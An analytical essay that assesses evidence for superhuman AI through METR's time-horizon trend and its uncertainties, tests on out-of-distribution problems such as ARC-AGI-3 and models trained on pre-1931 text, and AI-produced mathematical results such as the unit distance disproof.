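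The fitting method can also distort the numbers. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a software error that had penalised steep curves and so made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Even with the corrected method, better results can produce a shorter horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

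The figures for how long tasks take people are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates come within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

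Errors of this kind affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles too, and the slope of the line stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with several treatments of the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

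ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a bias the public data can't rule out. If so, those tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than the recorded times suggest, and horizons measured in ordinary professionals' hours would have doubled faster than the chart shows.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. The chart represents progress fairly only if each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, as METR assumes in fitting its curve.

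Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption on the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They let difficulty follow any curve that never falls as the time humans need increases, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside this range, the relationship is close to the straight line that METR assumes. A model that has just mastered 3-minute tasks is therefore close to mastering 30-minute ones, while the next tenfold increase takes much more improvement. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than a standard fit did.

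The finding mainly affects models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lay in or near the flat stretch. For the strongest models, the old and new fits are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability in the arbitrary units of their own formula instead of hours. After rescaling, the points lay almost exactly on METR's. Someone who distrusts the conversion to hours can therefore still accept that ability on these tasks has grown at a steady rate.

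Extrapolation depends on the conversion, though, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect tasks longer than the current ones to stay on the straight line. Horizons could jump while models barely improve if the curve has another flat stretch between a week and a month, or stall despite equally fast improvement if it gets steeper there. Nguyen and Fithian also cite work in which human time only weakly predicted AI success, both in understanding videos and across a wide range of labour-market tasks.

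### Extending the line to a working year

A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year. To grow from 12 hours to 2,000, a horizon has to increase by a factor of about 167, which takes about 7.4 doublings. The table counts from February 2026, when METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6. The last two columns start from the two ends of that estimate's interval.

| Doubling time | From 12 hours | Date reached | From 66 hours | From 5.3 hours |
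|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 months | June 2030 | 34 months | 60 months |
| 131 days | 32 months | October 2028 | 21 months | 37 months |
| 3.6 months | 27 months | May 2028 | 18 months | 31 months |

At 131 days per doubling, the twelvefold uncertainty about where the line starts moves the date by only about 16 months. Starting from a 40-hour week in November 2026 gives similar dates: March 2030, November 2028 and July 2028. Measurement errors have a limited effect on the date because the trend is exponential. METR noted in 2025 that even a tenfold error would shift the arrival of a given ability by only about two years.

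Requiring more reliability makes a larger difference. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only slightly over an hour, so reaching 2,000 hours would take about 11 doublings. At 131 days each, those would take 47 months, ending in January 2030.

These dates all assume the line stays straight for more than six doublings beyond the longest task in version 1.1. Suppose ability keeps growing at its present rate, but beyond 30 hours each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds twice as much difficulty as before. If the horizon initially doubles every 131 days, it then reaches one year after 58 months instead of 32. If each doubling of task time adds only half as much difficulty as before, it reaches one year after 19 months. Both cases are consistent with all of METR's measurements up to 30 hours.

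AI abilities could also start to grow at a different rate. Reinforcement learning already uses much of the training compute, so developers can no longer multiply their spending on it without greatly increasing total spending. This suggests that growth will slow, though AI systems could speed it up by doing more of the research themselves.

Checking whether a model has reached a year-long horizon would also be very expensive. To time two people on each of 50 year-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 100 years of skilled work. Instead, it would almost certainly have to estimate how long most of the tasks take people, as it already did for most tasks over eight hours.

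### What a year-long horizon would show

A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on software projects that take a competent newcomer a year, provided that the goal is clear from the start and a program can grade the result. Few year-long projects meet both conditions. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

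*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how models perform in the companies' own research. METR had no reliable estimates for the newest models, so Naam inferred their horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's index. At 80% success, the inferred horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures come to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

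The size of this gap is hard to interpret because some real requests are impossible to fulfil. If a quarter of them were impossible, a perfect system would succeed only 75% of the time, however short the task, and would have no 80% horizon. METR avoids this problem by testing tasks that people have completed or that its researchers believe people could complete. But impossible requests would have to be very common to explain the whole gap, so the comparison is still good evidence that a long horizon on METR's tasks overstates what a model can do in ordinary research.

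Even if the gap closed, human working time would be an awkward scale for detecting superhuman ability. METR measures a task's length by timing people who succeed at it. A conjecture that nobody can prove therefore has no measured length, and proving it wouldn't raise a model's time horizon unless someone assigned it a length without timing anyone. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting protein structures, but its time horizon would be roughly zero because it can't write software.

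A system could also have an infinite time horizon without being better than a competent engineer. Suppose it could do everything such an engineer could do given enough time, and nothing more. Its success rate would not fall as tasks got longer, so its horizon would be infinite. Some forecasters conclude from cases like this that horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. Even an infinite horizon, however, would not show that a system matched the best programmers. They can solve problems that an average programmer would never solve, even in ten years, so the difference can't be measured in hours of an average programmer's work.

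METR's time-horizon data provides no evidence about how much a large organisation can achieve. A horizon measures work that one person does step by step, as METR stressed in January 2026. METR deliberately excludes jobs that people could split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks. This makes it meaningless to extrapolate the trend to the low end of DeepMind's bar for superintelligence, which is the work of ten thousand experts over ten years. That work would take 200 million hours, which is 24 doublings from 12 hours, and at 131 days per doubling the trend would reach it in under nine years.

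The horizon also doesn't depend on how long the model takes. A system that did a year's work in a week would have the same horizon as one that took a year, but Genewein and colleagues' argument about fast copies depends on that difference in speed.

A year-long horizon would count most against the view that superhuman AI requires a new method. Its proponents often argue that current models can't keep learning during a long project or recover from their own mistakes, and a year-long task requires both. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to the broad claim, 30% to the view that superhuman ability stays within checkable fields, 20% to the view that progress stops near human level, and 20% to the view that a new method is necessary. Suppose also that the chance of a year-long horizon by 2030, without a new method, is 70%, 60%, 50% and 20% under these views, respectively. If models reach that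 horizon by then without a new method, the probability that one is necessary falls from 20% to 8%, and the probability of the broad claim rises from 30% to 40%. The probability that progress stops near human level falls only from 20% to 19%, because a human-level system could also complete a year of human work.

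## Tests on problems unlike the training data

A model might learn to finish week-long software projects by training on thousands of similar ones and still fail at kinds of problems that weren't in its training data. A system that is better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks would have to solve those too, and many sceptics expect that language models won't.

A problem is out of distribution for a model if it differs in kind from the examples the model was trained on. In the exact statistical version of this idea, the training examples come from one probability distribution and the test examples come from another, which often produces examples that the first would almost never produce. For language, someone still has to decide which differences matter. For example, there are about 8 × 10¹⁵ ways to pair two eight-digit numbers, some 400 times the 20 trillion tokens in a typical training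 set. Nearly every multiplication of that size is therefore new to a model, even though multiplication is a familiar kind of problem.

Even with an agreed definition, outsiders can rarely check whether a problem meets it. The leading developers keep their training data secret, including the problems they use for reinforcement learning. Searching the data would reveal copies of a test question, but not the same reasoning in different words. Researchers can be sure what a model was trained on only if they train it themselves, and the models they can afford to train are small. The tests below are ordered from least to most control over the training data, and the models mostly get smaller as control increases.

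### Familiar problems with altered details

*GSM8K*, the set of school mathematics problems that van Adrichem and colleagues used in their forecasts, has been on the public web since 2021. Researchers at Apple turned 100 of its problems into templates so that they could change the names and numbers while keeping the reasoning the same. They report in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) that every model they tested did worse when the numbers changed.

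A second version added a sentence that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer. In one problem, models had to work out how many kiwis someone picked over three days, and the added detail was that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, scored about 65 percentage points lower with the extra sentences. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, scored 17.5 points lower and still solved more than three quarters of the problems.

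The Apple researchers suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and do not really reason. Their results support this much better for Phi-3-mini than for o1-preview. The extra sentence also breaks a convention of school exercises, in which nearly every number is needed for the answer, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from a reasonable guess that the added number should be used.

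The test is more informative when a model fails it. A large drop in score shows that the model relied on details that shouldn't matter. A model that passes shows only that it can do school mathematics with new numbers, which is very close to what it was trained on.

### Puzzles of adjustable size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), by another group at Apple, tested models on puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Adding disks makes the puzzle harder but doesn't change the rules. The researchers compared models that write out long chains of reasoning with ordinary versions of similar models, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3.

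On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and generated less text. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning only delays the collapse in accuracy and that both kinds of model have the same fundamental limits.

A model's score can fall to zero as puzzles get longer without any sudden loss of ability. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 moves for 7 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 4,095 for 12. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and one mistake ruins the solution, it solves the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and under 2% with 12. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in reverse behind many "emergent" abilities, where scores rise suddenly although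 the model improves gradually.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, raises two other problems. First, a full solution for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, roughly five times what the experiment allowed. Second, some of the puzzles had no solution. In one, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so a perfect solver would also have scored zero.

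These objections explain the most dramatic results, but not all of them. Models also failed on river crossings with three pairs, which take only 11 moves. As noted in the reply, the length of a solution is a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty. Even a short puzzle may be hard for a model if it is rare on the web, which would fit the sceptics' view.

The reply recommends letting models express a solution in more than one way. Models that couldn't write out every move could write a short program that lists the moves for any number of disks. Few people could write out 32,767 moves without a mistake either. Because the broad claim includes tool use, the program is a fully acceptable answer when testing that claim.

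### New puzzles and games

The researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to avoid familiar material altogether. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, based only on basic ideas such as shape, number and symmetry.

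AI systems scored low on both versions at first and much higher later. On the first, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and by December of that year the company's o3 had reached 87.5% using a very large amount of compute per puzzle. Ordinary people had averaged about 64% on a comparable set. The second version was harder for AI systems but not much harder for people, who averaged about 60%. The winner of the 2025 competition on that version scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%.

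The competition results are weaker evidence about scaling than the size of the jump suggests. The entries have to run offline on limited hardware, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes them as purpose-built systems. A small program designed for grid puzzles can beat the average person at them without being useful for anything else.

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small games that come without instructions. Players have to experiment to learn what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post by ddxgz from that spring, reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, against a human baseline of 100%.

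Later in the year GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two versions of the software that connects the model to the games. Between moves, the standard version carries over only the notes the model saves. The other version, called the provider adapter, also carries over the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work.

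| Reasoning effort | Score with standard software | Score with provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the model scored almost as well at the lowest setting as at the highest. With the standard software, its highest score at any setting was 62.7%. Much of the model's apparent inability to solve unfamiliar games was therefore trouble keeping track of them. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should succeed with the standard software, which also makes comparisons between companies fairer. ARC Prize presents reporting both set-ups as a new policy, so the spring scores are probably best compared with the 62.7%, which is still a very large rise.

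The human baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions among those who finished, out of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not choose for skill at puzzles. With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage here, because it assumed an AI system would have to explore much more before it understood a game. It made this prediction before the launch, so the prediction's failure is stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards would be.

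In its notes, GPT-6 Astra described each game as a set of rules and invented a compact notation for the positions of objects and its planned moves. When another set-up allowed it to run code, it wrote small programs for individual games. In a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

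OpenAI may have trained the model on many similar games. ARC Prize keeps the scored games off the public web, which prevents a model from memorising them, but anyone can play the public games and build thousands more in the same style. If OpenAI did this, the model was tested on new games of a familiar kind. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from such training.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it does not show AGI. The games are small, their rules involve no chance, and each has a definite goal. Beating the median member of the public is also far from beating the best humans. Because software can check whether a player has won, the result fits the broad claim and the view that models become superhuman only where answers can be checked equally well. It counts against the view that language models need a new method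 before they can learn an unfamiliar environment from a few observations.

Cost is still a weak point. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which is $139 a game even if all 135 games were scored. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

### Models trained from scratch on known data

Researchers who train a model themselves know exactly what is new to it. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (August 2025), Zhao and colleagues trained small language models on strings of letters and a few operations, such as replacing each letter with one further along the alphabet or moving every letter some number of places along the string. The models learned to write out the intermediate steps before the answer, as large models do when they reason. The researchers then changed the operations, the length of the strings or the wording of the question.

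The models were almost always right on combinations in their training data and almost always wrong on new ones, where they often wrote plausible steps that led to a wrong answer. A little further training on the new combinations made the models accurate on them too, which suggests that they had learned particular patterns rather than general operations. Zhao and colleagues concluded that this kind of reasoning is a "mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution.

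The conclusion is convincing for those small models, but extending it to large ones is much riskier. People who believe in scaling think that general skills emerge when a big network has to predict an enormous variety of text, and the experiment's strict control removed both the size and the variety. A tiny network trained on a handful of letter operations would probably have failed whether or not those people are right, because little in its training would lead it to learn anything more general.

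Another such experiment comes close to a fairer version of the thought experiment about Newton, in which a model would try to derive the law of gravitation from planetary positions. A team including the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan gave an AI model of orbital mechanics invented planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (科技日报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting in *Nature*, the model learned something but didn't find the law. It produced a different incorrect law of gravitation for each planetary system.

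This can happen because predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing what causes it. A planet repeats nearly the same ellipse, so a model can extend the curve from its shape alone. Newton's law is more general because it applies to every planet, moon and falling apple. The force between any two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. Training that rewards only predicting the next position doesn't particularly favor one general rule over many local ones that predict equally well.

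In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa, the study's lead author, explains that the team asked whether AI models have so far made the step from good predictions to an understanding of the world, not whether they can. The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee understanding. It is weaker evidence about large language models, which can propose a formula, test it with a program and discard it if it fails on a second planetary system.

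### Models that have read only old text

The most ambitious proposal is to train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested this as a test for AGI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at the same company, had already predicted that language models would fail. His paper *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes deduction, which derives consequences from premises; induction, which generalises from many cases; and abduction, which proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy argues that Einstein must have relied on abduction, because he had too few observations for induction and could not have deduced the premises of his own theory. Zahavy thinks language models lack the mechanism for abduction. He accepts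 that a model could plausibly do the deductive work if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, and suggests that models of the physical world could supply the missing mechanism.

The historical part of this argument is stronger than the part about machines. With no instructions and few observations, GPT-6 Astra formed correct hypotheses about the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which is abduction on a small scale. The games use ideas such as walls, keys and moving guards, though, while Einstein had to give up the assumption that space is flat. Zahavy could be right about leaps that large, but would then need to explain why a system that can make small leaps can never make a large one.

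Several groups have built models with old cutoff dates, though none stops exactly at 1911. *GPT-1905* stops just before Einstein's first papers on relativity. According to daily.dev, the University of Zurich's Ranke-4B comes in five versions, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents the largest of the four models.

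| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | about 40 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

These are tiny collections by modern standards. A typical large model is trained on 20 trillion tokens, about 370 times as many as TypewriterLM. Talkie used about a thirtieth of the compute used to train Chinchilla, a model from 2022. Much of the old text is also of poor quality because software has to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional scans learns 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies that people typed out. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%.

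Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web pages, using the same design and compute, to separate the effect of old text from the effect of small size. Talkie did about as well as its twin at basic language and arithmetic but worse on tests of knowledge. The gap shrank by about half when the researchers removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930.

They also asked models trained on pre-1931 text to write programs in Python, which dates from 1991 and is therefore certainly outside the training distribution. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than their modern counterparts, and their correct answers were all single lines or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model correctly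 wrote the decoding function, which required only changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Performance improved slowly but steadily with model size.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something closer to Hassabis's test. According to 科技日报, Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena that physicists of the time could observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. The model mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like old physics but did not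 connect the phenomena.

### Keeping the future out

The test isn't fair if the training data includes even a short account of relativity, and it is hard to keep later text out of that data. The version of talkie that Levine and colleagues released contains information about the New Deal, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books can have modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record wrong dates. Scanning software that uses language models is more accurate than older software but sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages.

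Luo and colleagues measured leakage with 1,744 questions about events between 1700 and 2025. Under their looser standard, an answer counts if it gives correct information about the event beyond what the question states. Talkie met this standard for 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it (about nine events). The better version of TypewriterLM met it for 20.5% and 0.3%. The models can recall only part of their intended training data, so the data probably also contains more about later events than these answers show.

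The researchers traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals. A catalogue may list every volume of a series under the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be misdated to before 1913. This is a particular problem for Hassabis's test, because physicists publish in long-running journals. A 1,000-token summary of general relativity would be one part in 54 million of TypewriterLM's text, so a low average leakage rate can't rule it out.

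Training after pretraining can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by allowing only answers built from words in the original documents, but a modern model still helped write the questions.

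The prompt can also give away part of the answer. Physics had many unresolved questions in 1911, and much of Einstein's achievement was seeing which of them mattered. A researcher who describes the photoelectric effect, or a person in a falling lift, has already made that choice for the model. Researchers who know the answer can also recognise it easily in the model's output. If 1% of a model's answers come close to the right idea by luck, a researcher who reads 200 of them has an 87% chance of finding at least one that does.

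Testers would be less likely to give away the answer if they asked for a numerical prediction. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). His finished theory of 1915 gave about twice as much, 1.7 arcseconds, because it also accounts for the curvature of space. If a model derived the larger figure from its own equations, before anyone told it that the smaller one was wrong, that would be much stronger evidence than suggestive remarks about curved space.

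### What success or failure would show

The gap between the science of 1911 and general relativity is much smaller than the gap in the DeepMind thought experiment, where a model starts from the science of Newton's predecessors. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, and mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. But most of this work was in German, French or Italian, and TypewriterLM and talkie were trained mainly or only on English, so their training data may not include the papers Einstein started from.

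A failure by any model of this size would therefore be very weak evidence against the broad claim. Suppose a reader gives the broad claim a 30% chance of being right, and thinks such a model has a 1% chance of finding general relativity if it is right and a 0.1% chance if AI needs a new method. Failure would lower the reader's belief in the claim only to 29.8%, because it was almost certain either way. Success would raise that belief to 81%, because it is ten times as likely if the claim is right.

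That holds only if nothing gives the answer away. If there is a 5% chance that a leaked document or a helpful prompt does so, the probability of success is about 6% under the broad claim and 5.1% under its rival. The ratio drops to about 1.2, and the reader's belief rises only to 33%. Because success is so unlikely without a leak, even a small risk of one removes nearly all of the evidence.

Failure would be more informative with larger models, but there may not be enough old text to train them. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which nobody expected to make discoveries in physics. Hassabis's test can't show what a model with GPT-6 Astra's reasoning ability and only the knowledge available in 1911 would do, unless someone finds a way to teach a model to reason that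 well without teaching it modern science. Reinforcement learning on mathematics known in 1911 might be one way, and it would test the broad claim more directly than pretraining alone.

Testing a model on many discoveries, including easier ones, would be more useful than testing it on one famous discovery, which it could only pass or fail. A researcher could choose 50 findings of varying difficulty from the years after the model's training data ends, mix in false ones that sounded equally plausible at the time, and ask the model which are true and why. Even a small model would get some right, so the researcher could compare its score with guessing and with the scores of larger models.

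### When a failure shows a limit of the method

Past results on these tests are a reason for caution in interpreting failures. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 was equally consistent with a basic flaw in language models and with a weakness that the next generation would not have. The second explanation proved right within months. It had also proved right earlier for the Word in Context test, which GPT-3 failed and PaLM passed.

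The easiest way to find out whether a low score is due to the model or the test is to change the test and keep the model the same. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by more than a third of the scale when the software preserved its reasoning, so the lower score was partly due to the software. Failures on the impossible river crossings gave no information about any model's ability. If a model still fails when it has enough room to answer, a sensible way to keep notes and a problem that someone has proved solvable, the failure can at least be attributed to the model.

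To show that failures on unfamiliar problems are due to the method itself, researchers need to compare models that differ only in scale. If larger models trained on the same kind of data do steadily better on familiar problems, but scores on unfamiliar ones stay flat over several orders of magnitude of compute, more scale is unlikely to help. The Python experiment makes this kind of comparison, and scores rise slightly with scale. This mildly supports the case for scaling, although progressing from one-line programs to useful software could take more text than existed in 1930.

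## New discoveries, and the argument from their absence

A model trained on old texts can pass the relativity test because a document containing the answer leaked into its training data. That can't happen with a discovery nobody has made yet. For several years, critics of scaling pointed out that language models had made no new discoveries.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2023 that language models had memorised much of what people have written, but had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice such connections, for instance that findings from two separate branches of medicine together suggest a cure. Language models have since made discoveries in mathematics, so the premise no longer holds. But the same reasoning still applies to every field where AI has discovered little, so it matters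 when a lack of discoveries counts as evidence.

### When an absence counts

The absence of a discovery by a given date counts against the broad claim only if the claim made a discovery likely by that date. Suppose a reader gives the broad claim a 30% chance of being true and gives the other 70% to a rival view that language models can repeat human knowledge but hardly ever add to it. If the rival view is true, the chance of a discovery by the end of 2025 was 2%. The table shows the probability the reader would give the broad claim after seeing no discovery by then, for three different probabilities of a discovery under that claim.

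| Probability of a discovery by 2025 under the broad claim | Likelihood ratio if none appears | Belief if none appears | Belief if one appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 26% | 81% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 18% | 91% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 4% | 95% |

In the first row, as with the relativity test, failure lowers the reader's belief only slightly, from 30% to 26%, while success raises it to 81%. This reader gives a discovery a 7.4% chance, and the average of 81% and 26%, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must equal the starting belief of 30%. Anyone who took the lack of discoveries as slight evidence against scaling was therefore committed to a large change of mind if a discovery appeared.

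Patel's argument is strong only if something like the last row is right, which the comparison with a well-read person is meant to show. But that person would have had years to think, while the models of 2023 answered almost at once. A discovery also depends on someone asking a good question and recognising a good answer among many bad ones. Most importantly, the forecast is about models much larger than those of 2023. The lack of discoveries was good evidence that GPT-4 was not a superhuman scientist, but much weaker evidence about its successors.

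Each year without a discovery is further evidence against the broad claim. If the chance of a discovery in each year, given none before, is 20% under the broad claim and 2% under its rival, three years without one lower a 30% belief in the broad claim to 19%. On those numbers, sceptics who grew somewhat more doubtful between 2023 and 2025 were reasoning correctly, but great confidence wasn't justified.

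The absence of discoveries also means less if no one was looking for them. Many discoveries depend on making interesting conjectures or applying techniques from one field to a seemingly unrelated one, and in 2025 Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* listed both among the abilities its data could not measure.

It was also easy to make the opposite mistake of seeing a discovery where there was none. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to Erdős problems that the main online list still counted as open. Within months, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems on that list to "solved", mostly by searching the literature better. This work was useful, but it wasn't the kind of discovery Patel was asking for.

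### The first famous problem

By late 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of 67 mathematical problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

The problem is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 2n pairs. A finer grid with a spacing of 1/5 gives about 6n pairs, because each point away from the edge has twelve others at distance 1. Four of them are 5 steps away along a row or column, and eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5².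 A spacing of 1/√65 gives about 8n pairs, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

Choosing numbers that are the sum of two squares in more and more ways raises the number of pairs per point without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement would exceed this kind of growth.

The model disproved Erdős's conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that it used advanced results from algebraic number theory to construct arrangements of n points with about n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is roughly 10⁻³⁸. The advantage is too small to see in a drawing, since n^ε reaches 2 only when n has about 3 × 10³⁷ digits. But the conjecture ruled out any fixed ε above zero, so even this one is enough to refute it. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised ε to about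 0.014, so that n^ε reaches 2 with about 10²² points.

Erdős's grids already used some number theory, on sums of two squares. The model used much deeper number theory to construct arrangements that are not square grids, and proved that these grow faster. It had applied a technique from one field to a question in another. A year earlier, Epoch AI had been unable to test for this ability.

People sometimes argue that a problem must have been easy because it was solved, but that argument is weak for the unit distance problem. According to vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, Thomas Bloom put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems on 16 April, 34 days before it was solved, partly to correct the impression that such problems were puzzles nobody had tried.

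### The October release

One solved problem might have been luck, if the model happened to suit the question. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most branches of mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) picks out about a dozen and thinks any one of them could have been the result of the year in its area.

OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, and a proof in Lean accompanies the paper. The conjecture concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard, so a fast method that does it almost certainly doesn't exist.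 It implies similar limits for a large family of related problems.

Another of the proofs shows that L = BPL. L is the class of problems a computer can solve with very little memory, which grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the class it can solve with the same memory if it is also allowed to flip coins and have a small chance of error. The two classes are equal, so flipping coins doesn't let the computer solve any more problems. Aaronson says nobody seriously doubted this, but a community of researchers had worked on proving it.

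Some of the other answers surprised people. Most researchers had expected a negative answer to the Unitary Synthesis Problem, a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, but the answer was positive.

The conditions of the release matter as much as the list. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, collected them:

| Condition | October release |
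|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 (about 9%) |
| Fully solved, by OpenAI's account | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | a further 27% |
| Counterexamples, as opposed to general proofs | 21% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 |
| Approximate computing cost per result | $100 to $1,000 |

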